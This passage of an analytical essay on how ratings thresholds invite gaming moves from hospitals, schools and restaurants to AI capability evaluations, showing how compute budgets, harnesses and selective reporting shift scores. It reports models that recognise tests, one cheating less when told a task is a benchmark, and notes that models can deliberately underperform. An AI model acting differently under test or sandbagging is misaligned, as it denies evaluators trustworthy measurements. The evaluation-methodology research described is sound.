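Smooth waiting times did not rule out manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients they classed as unfit or unavailable for surgery, and time spent suspended did not count towards the wait. They could also remove patients from the list. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit if not treated within three months. For each extra percentage point in that share, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Some of the removals and suspensions may have been overdue corrections to the lists, but the researchers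 could not follow what happened to those patients.

Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. It is doubtful that the targets caused this, because hospitals under more pressure did no better or worse on mortality than those under less. Something else that differed between the countries may be responsible. Together, these results are good evidence that the targets shortened waits without obvious harm to the patients whom hospitals treated, but only weak evidence that they saved lives.

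### Which pupils benefit

When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, real teaching effort can also bunch around the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil from 57 to 60 improves the school's figures, but raising another from 20 to 50 does not, even though the second pupil has learned much more. A school that wants a better rating will therefore focus on pupils who are close to passing.

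Results from Chicago's schools fit this prediction. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the city's 1996 testing reforms and the federal No Child Left Behind law of 2002. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably after both among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged, who most needed help. The gains in the middle probably reflected real learning.

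School ratings in Texas helped low-scoring students, but only at some schools. In the 1990s, the state rated high schools as Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, mainly by the share of students who passed tests in reading, writing and maths. To be Acceptable, a school needed 25% of its students to pass each test in 1995, and the threshold rose by 5 percentage points a year to 50% in 2000, so the same school could be safe one year and at risk of a Low-Performing rating in another. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues compared students from different years at the same school and followed them to age 25 in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*.

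Students whose school was at risk of a Low-Performing rating scored higher in maths. They were also more likely to finish high school on time and to complete a four-year college degree, and they earned about 1% more at age 25. Almost all the benefit went to students who had scored poorly before high school. The earnings gain is stronger evidence of real learning than the higher test scores, because a school can raise scores by coaching students for the test but has little way to manipulate their wages ten years later.

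Test scores did not rise at schools close to the Recognized tier. Low-scoring students there took fewer maths courses, were less likely to go on to college and earned less as adults. Deming and colleagues found strong but indirect evidence that these schools had classified weak students as needing special education, which exempted those students from the tests that counted. This selection did lasting harm, although every recorded score could have been accurate.

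The contrast with Chicago may be partly due to where the cutoffs were. A Texas school trying to get 30% or 40% of its students to pass a fairly basic test had to teach some of its weaker students, because they were near the pass mark. Deming and colleagues compared schools under more and less pressure within one system, so they could not tell whether Texas students as a whole would have done better without the ratings.

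### Weak incentives within a tier

A tier also gives those safely inside it little reason to improve. In Las Vegas, where a restaurant keeps its A with up to 10 demerits, about 81% of the routine inspections that found violations between January 2014 and March 2020 ended in an A. A restaurant with 3 demerits and one with 10 usually displayed the same card.

Makofske (2020), in *Disclosure Policies in Inspection Programs*, used the city's downgrade for repeated violations to estimate how much improvement the city was missing. Because of the downgrade, one restaurant with 8 demerits may receive an A while another with 8 receives a B. At the next inspection, downgraded restaurants had 17% to 27% fewer demerits than restaurants with the same history of scores that were not downgraded. The 17% estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which matched restaurants on their last four scores.

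Makofske argues that posting the number of demerits would give restaurants in the A range a similar, if weaker, push. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A card showing 8 demerits instead of 3 is much less embarrassing than a B, and a restaurant that has just repeated a violation knows what to fix. Posting the number would at least make each demerit visible, much like the smooth reward in the simple model.

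The four-hour target has a similar weakness past the cutoff. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target for that patient and gains nothing under it by hurrying, even though the danger to the patient keeps growing. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. This is only an association, but it suggests that a target can leave out the patients for whom further delay matters most.

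The size of a spike at a cutoff doesn't show whether ratings have improved real quality, because bunching measures distortion near the cutoff and a rating's value depends on how people behave across the whole range of scores. Suppose a city begins grading 1,000 restaurants, and inspectors wrongly lift 50 of them into the A range. If another 300 restaurants have repaired their sinks and got rid of their mice, the city's food is probably safer despite the false grades. If instead several hundred restaurants with a secure A have stopped trying, the food is probably less safe, and the spike could be exactly the same size.

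## Experiments on how far an AI capability score can move

When an inspector leaves out a violation, a restaurant's score changes without any change in the kitchen. An AI model's score can also change without any change in the model, because it depends on how much computing the testers allow, which tools they supply and which runs they report. It may also depend on whether the model recognises the test. In 2025 and 2026 researchers measured several of these effects by keeping the model fixed and varying the test. Their experiments show how far a tester could move a score. They don't show that developers move scores on purpose, and many of the choices that lower a score are simply cheaper or customary.

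### Computing budget and number of attempts

Most tests of AI agents stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that runs out of tokens is scored as failing, even if it could have solved the task with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much this affects scores. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual and let them answer each question many times, counting the best answer.

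| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Points gained from larger budget | Points gained from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
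| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%. By contrast, HealthBench scores hardly changed even with 600 times the usual budget.

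Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best measurements. AISI reports a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At 80% reliability, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours to 14. AISI says the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

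A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do.

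AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. The increase from 2 million to 50 million is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. The model would then score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and reach 20% at about 14 million. If the cutoff were 20%, a tester who stopped at 10 million would report that the model was below the threshold. In AISI's actual tests, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

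These larger tests were not especially expensive. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model.

A bigger budget doesn't always help, even in hacking. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model usually ran out of tokens when it failed tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, yet a substantially larger budget hardly raised its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored finished runs, counting a success only if it came within a lower spending limit, so even the model's actions were the same in each comparison. Success on Cybench rose unevenly with the limit, while extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive work. Testers therefore can't tell from an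 exhausted budget whether a larger one would have helped. They have to raise it and see whether the score levels off.

Extra attempts help a model the way a second inspection helps a restaurant get an A. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. The 67% figure is often the relevant one for hacking, where an attacker can try again and may need to succeed only once.

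Attackers also usually learn quickly whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is slow or missing. That probably includes much laboratory biology, so the hacking results may be a poor guide to tests for biological weapons.

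### Tools, time limits and further training

A model uses a computer through a harness, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. Changing the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 by 20 percentage points and that of the smaller GPT 5.4 mini by 30. When the researchers allowed more time, the gap closed for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini. The slower harness had mostly been running out of time, so the original gaps were poor evidence of what the models could do.

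Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, although people had reviewed them all before release. In one, the automatic marker required the model to leave a database file exactly as it was, but the instructions didn't say so. Repairing the tasks raised accuracy by more than 10 points in some cases, but the two weakest systems scored slightly lower. A company that sells coding software has a good reason to report a fault that makes its product fail. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same fault would lower the score, which the developer would prefer, so it might go unreported for longer.

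Further training can move a score even more. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The experiment tested chat rather than weapons capabilities, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, it suggests that testers who don't train a model on the relevant subject could get a much lower score than a determined user would.

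A weak test of this kind is reassuring even if every sentence in the results is true. "The model solved 17.5% of the tasks" accurately describes the run with 10 million tokens, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model can't do more.

How hard testers need to work to draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that for misuse it may be enough to match what criminals could get out of the model. If the worry is that a model will cause harm by itself, testers need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how they could show they had. Even the easier standard leaves developers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to match its elicitation to attackers' resources, and comments that the policy could say more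 about what resources it assumes attackers have. A developer that assumes poorly equipped attackers can keep such a promise with a small budget.

### Choosing which results to report

Testers can also move a score by running a test several times and reporting only some of the results. Chatbot Arena's organisers allowed a few companies to enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google.

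To see what this was worth, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is easily explained by luck, but a company that could publish only the higher score would keep the benefit. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.)

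Companies in the Arena wanted high scores, and its organisers allowed the private testing. The study is therefore evidence that companies try many versions when allowed to, but not that any has selected low scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The same arithmetic applies to lowering a score. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the lowest of five runs is 1.16 standard deviations below the model's true average, so reporting only that run lowers the expected score by about 5.8 points. In the next table, the true average is 52 and a model passes as safe if it scores below 50.

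| Number of runs | Expected fall from reporting only the lowest | Chance that the lowest is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 34% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 57% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 99% |

A tester who reported the average of five runs would pass the model wrongly only 19% of the time. Picking the lowest run would make little difference on a test with many tasks and steady results, because the score would vary little between runs. Choosing among versions of a model can have a larger effect, since some versions really are weaker on a given test.

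Choices made in analysing the runs can also change a score. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates time horizons by comparing models' results with how long people took on the same tasks. It bases most of those times on the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that allowing for failed human attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, even though the models' results are the same. The estimated rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A threshold set at a particular horizon would therefore be more sensitive to such choices than one based on the rate of improvement.

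The choice of tasks can matter far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that time horizons based on public tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for comparable models on its own research work. That ratio is rough, because Naam converted a general index of ability into a horizon and did not run one model on both sets of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of its own tasks, the new figures mostly stayed within the old margins of error. These results suggest that horizons may change much more when ordinary work replaces tidy, self-contained tasks than when similar tasks replace them.

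### Models that recognise a test

In Las Vegas, restaurants had fewer violations when staff could find out that an inspector was already in the building. AI models increasingly detect that they are being tested, sometimes without any mention of it in their answers.

Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behaviour use tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it treated the situation as a test. A transcript gets a high score if the model did so and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 got a high score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model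 look better than it is, or by how much.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, with one task and one added sentence, and calls it very tentative.

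Both measurements concern how models behave, so they don't establish how much recognizing a test changes a capability score. A model that cheats less when it recognizes a test may still try just as hard to solve a difficult problem. But models can also deliberately underperform on tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model knew it was being tested.

### Tests that every new model passes

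Many dangerous-capability evaluations give a model tasks that are easier than causing the harm the testers are worried about. A model that fails them is probably below the threshold, just as a pupil who fails an arithmetic test almost certainly can't do calculus. Passing doesn't settle whether a model is above or below the threshold, so once every new model passes, the test is saturated and can no longer show that a model is below it. The test also can't show how far a model is above the test's own level.

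Saturation first appears as very wide margins of error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50%-reliability time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a threshold were set at a 40-hour working week, that result could not show whether the model was above or below it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

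AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its hacking tests so that it can compare results over time. Even with that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks. Without it, success rates are so high that time horizons become "impossible to calculate", according to AISI, quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The limit keeps the tests hard enough to compare models, but the results then understate what the models can do.

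*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for how gaps in test coverage delay a warning. It places abilities on a single scale of danger and estimates a model's level as the highest that any test detects. If tests detect abilities at a constant rate r at each level above the threshold, and the model has passed the threshold by a distance d, the chance of detecting the crossing is 1 − e^(−rd). With r = 1, that chance is 39% for a model half a unit past the threshold and 86% for one two units past it. If no test covers levels above the threshold, r is zero there and the crossing will not be detected, however capable the model becomes.

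Harder tests restore some of the lost information. In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models can still fail such a task, but a person has to decide what counts as useful, which brings back some of the discretion that automatic scoring had removed.

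## Reported results near AI capability thresholds

The experiments show that a tester could push a model's score below a threshold without changing the model. It is harder to establish whether any developer has done so, because most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers and developers keep many of the relevant results private. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best case to examine because it includes a number, Anthropic's estimate came very close to that number, and METR has read both the public and the private account of the estimate.

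### Anthropic's factor of 2

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of AI progress, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions for meeting it. One year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought at the old pace. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Each condition leaves room for judgement. For example, a company that measured progress at 2.1 times the normal rate could still conclude that hiring had caused most of the increase.

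In the public version of its August risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the full, unpublished text was less confident. In that text, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

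In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa adds that the number came from just one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and that METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

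The public statement accurately described the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty around it. If the standard error is 0.1, there is about a 38% chance that the true figure is above 2. If it is 0.3, the chance is 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower these percentages, but readers of the public version could not have known that the company considered a crossing plausible.

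However, METR did not conclude that Anthropic's answer was wrong. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic also based its conclusion on being fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, since a speed-up with other causes would not count.

### METR's estimate for October

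From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

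The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on which models the analyst includes, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

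Including unreleased models, by contrast, raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes how the figure rose over a few weeks and attributes the last increase to the addition of recent internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

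| Estimated speed-up | Who made the estimate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic | Public risk report, August |
| 1.97 | METR | One leading indicator in the private risk report |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic | Document released with Claude Opus 5.5, September |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic | Document released with a Claude Haiku model |
| 1.9 | METR | Capability index, with unreleased Anthropic models |
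| 1.4 | METR | Capability index, with all developers' models |

No row has a central figure above 2, but this is weak evidence of bunching. METR made half of the estimates and had no obvious reason to prefer a low number. The figures also rely on overlapping data about the same company, so they are closer to one observation than to six.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well past 2. If the uncertainty above 1.9 falls off roughly like half of a bell curve, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. With a result this close, the conclusion depends mainly on the burden of proof. A company that counts the threshold as crossed only when crossing is more likely than not would conclude that it hasn't crossed it, while a company that has to show it is clearly below the threshold could not do so.

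Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

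Doubling the pace of progress is also much harder than it sounds, so individual researchers' impressions are a poor guide to whether it has happened. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with the pace of progress only doubling.

A model's ability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, work must increase by the square of the increase in results, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.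 Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and the poll is weak evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions. The calculation still explains why an engineer who feels twice as productive may work at a company far from the threshold.

### The threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its official position in a securities filing as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic added that it had missed one in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold.

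Anthropic said it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough. The day before, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

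Relying on expectations lets a company respond sooner than waiting for benchmark results. Benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when people built the models, so a company that waits for a clear trend in them will learn of an acceleration months late. Anthropic says that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. It has to act on a forecast if it wants safeguards in place before the risk arrives.

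Outsiders cannot check that forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it saw but could not describe, and the filing omits the names of the models Anthropic has in mind and the size and date of the acceleration it expects. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Readers therefore know which side of the threshold Anthropic has chosen, but have little basis for judging whether the right time to choose it was August, November or next year.

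### Motives

The private and public versions of the August report differ in the direction that the theory of bunching predicts. The public version made the model sound more clearly below the threshold than Anthropic's analysis justified. But this is only weak evidence that the company wanted to mislead anyone.

Anthropic gave METR the private version and then let it publish its criticism. The 1.97 that makes the public wording look evasive comes from Anthropic's own figures. Three months later, the company declared the threshold met, using the looser of the two standards in its policy. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have cited METR's 1.9 and said it was still waiting for better data.

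METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is plausible, but a company would also say it if the details were embarrassing. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

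Confidentiality also can't fully explain the August wording, because "Our estimate is close to 2, and we may have exceeded it" would have revealed little more about Anthropic's methods than "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

The notch at this threshold seems fairly small, which weakens the motive for dishonesty. Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, do more security research, and test its models' aims more thoroughly. These plans take money and staff time but do not require the company to stop training or selling models.

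By November, the share sale had made the incentives harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the offering was 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Investors may dislike a safety threshold that could slow the company down, but they may also be impressed by a company whose AI doubles the speed of its research. Leaving a known risk out of a prospectus also invites lawsuits, so the company's lawyers have reason to prefer an early admission. The November decision might reflect caution about AI, securities law, or both.

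METR also had mild conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also acknowledged that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. None of this suggests that METR softened its findings, but unlike a city restaurant inspector, METR needs the company's permission to come back.

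### A survey of 16 employees

Six months before the August report, Anthropic had much less to go on. In February 2026 its automated tests were saturated, so it based its decision that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold mainly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff who had used the model. (The threshold then concerned the automation of researchers' work, not the pace of progress.)

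METR reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no".

A small sample can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought that a model qualified, a random group of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19). But the main problem, which a larger survey would not have solved, is that employees were judging something they had never seen. They could say what the model did for them that month, but the threshold depended on what it could do with better tools and more freedom. People are often wrong about such things even when they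 have no stake in the answer.

These employees had a stake in the result, since a "yes" could have meant delay and extra work for their company. There is no evidence that anyone slanted an answer for that reason. Still, the New York teachers who raised exam scores also had no orders or bonuses to do so. They resolved doubtful cases in the direction they preferred, and a survey about a threshold consists almost entirely of such cases.

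METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. The later factor-of-2 threshold covers this possibility.

Despite all this, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it was automating research in any important field. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, although its published argument could not establish that. An outsider who checks only whether a developer's verdicts turn out to be correct would miss this kind of weakness until a verdict was wrong.

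The February problem remained in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

### Crossings declared without proof

Developers have also treated their own models as being on the unfavourable side of a threshold when they could have argued otherwise. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards (AI Safety Level 3), although it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times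 as high with the model's help as those with only the internet.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. In August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a similar decision with much larger consequences.

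These decisions show that developers do not always use their discretion to stay below a threshold. At least two companies sometimes choose caution when in doubt, so a threshold can have an effect before anyone proves that a model has crossed it.

The earlier decisions are weaker evidence about what happens when crossing a threshold is burdensome. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months building the safeguards they activated in 2025, so by then a crossing added fairly little burden. In the simple model of bunching, a small incentive produces little movement. Astra is a better test because OpenAI had already paused some training and still announced the possible crossing before finishing its assessment.

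Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to treat their thresholds as "serious but not literal". On this view, a company whose model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless will change the line or otherwise ignore the result. If a model falls just short but is obviously dangerous, the company will act as though the model had crossed. Mowshowitz thinks the major developers' decisions so far have mostly been good, but would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing should not count, because a rushed company can always find a reason to dismiss one.

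Such discretion protects the public only if the company judges danger well and honestly. In August 2025, researchers at Oxford published a survey of experts on the possibility that companies will underestimate their models' risks to stay below their thresholds. Experts can judge whether this temptation is realistic, and the economic models give the same reason for concern, but we can learn how often companies give in to it only from their decisions.

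### Could anyone detect bunching?

With enough decisions, an outsider could in principle test for bunching as researchers did with restaurants. Suppose 20 models have true abilities close to a threshold and, without distortion, each is equally likely to land on either side. Chance alone would put 14 or more of them on the safe side 5.8% of the time and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least 15 of the 20 on the safe side. With five models, all five would have to be on the safe side, and with four, even all four would not be enough.

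A test on 20 models could miss even a large distortion. The next table covers a scenario where developers report some share of the models that belong just above the line as being below it.

| Share of models just above the line that developers report as below | Expected share on the safe side | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2% (a false alarm) |
| 20% | 60% | 13% |
| 44% | 72% | 50% |
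| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

The middle row uses the rate at which New York teachers raised exam scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. That manipulation was unmistakable in 1.6 million exams, but at the same rate, the test would miss it half the time in a sample of 20 AI models. With 30 models, the chance of detection rises to 81%, and at least 20 of them would have to be on the safe side for the test to detect manipulation.

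Finding 20 models close to a threshold is difficult because capability rises quickly. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index with about a month of progress. If "close" means within 3 points on either side of a threshold, a developer's models would cross that six-point range in about four months. A developer that released a new leading model every two months would have only two models in the range. Collecting 20 cases would therefore take ten such thresholds, or twenty if progress doubled in speed while the release schedule stayed the same.

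Combining results from several thresholds creates a more awkward problem, because honest judgements can then look like bunching. A restaurant can get an A this year and a B the next, but a developer's models usually cross a capability threshold once, and later models stay above it. After the first crossing, the developer has little reason to keep publishing judgements about that threshold. Suppose it honestly judges three models to be below a threshold and one above, then stops. Five such thresholds yield 15 results below and five above, which is just enough for the test to indicate bunching.

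The calculation also assumes that the 20 judgements are independent, but the same staff assess successive models with similar tests, so an error about one model is likely to recur with the next. In an extreme case, the 20 models would form five groups of four, with all four in a group always on the same side. If so, at least 15 models would fall on the safe side by chance 19% of the time, instead of 2%.

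Precaution could hide a real distortion in the same data. If developers rated 44% of the models just above the line as below it, and out of caution rated 44% of those just below it as above it, half of all the models would still be on each side. The test would detect no distortion, although 44% of the ratings would be wrong.

Before running any test, an analyst also has to know which models were close to the threshold. A restaurant's score shows how close it was to a cutoff, but AI developers rarely publish a model's distance from a threshold. If the analyst has to rely on the company to say that a model was close, the company's wording determines which cases enter the data. For example, the August report's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97.

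Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned not to release a model that seemed more powerful than its best released one. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to mention it in the risk report. Even for public models, measurements of the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting worse, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When the margin of error around each score widens, more models might be close to the threshold, but it is harder to tell from the scores which side they belong on.

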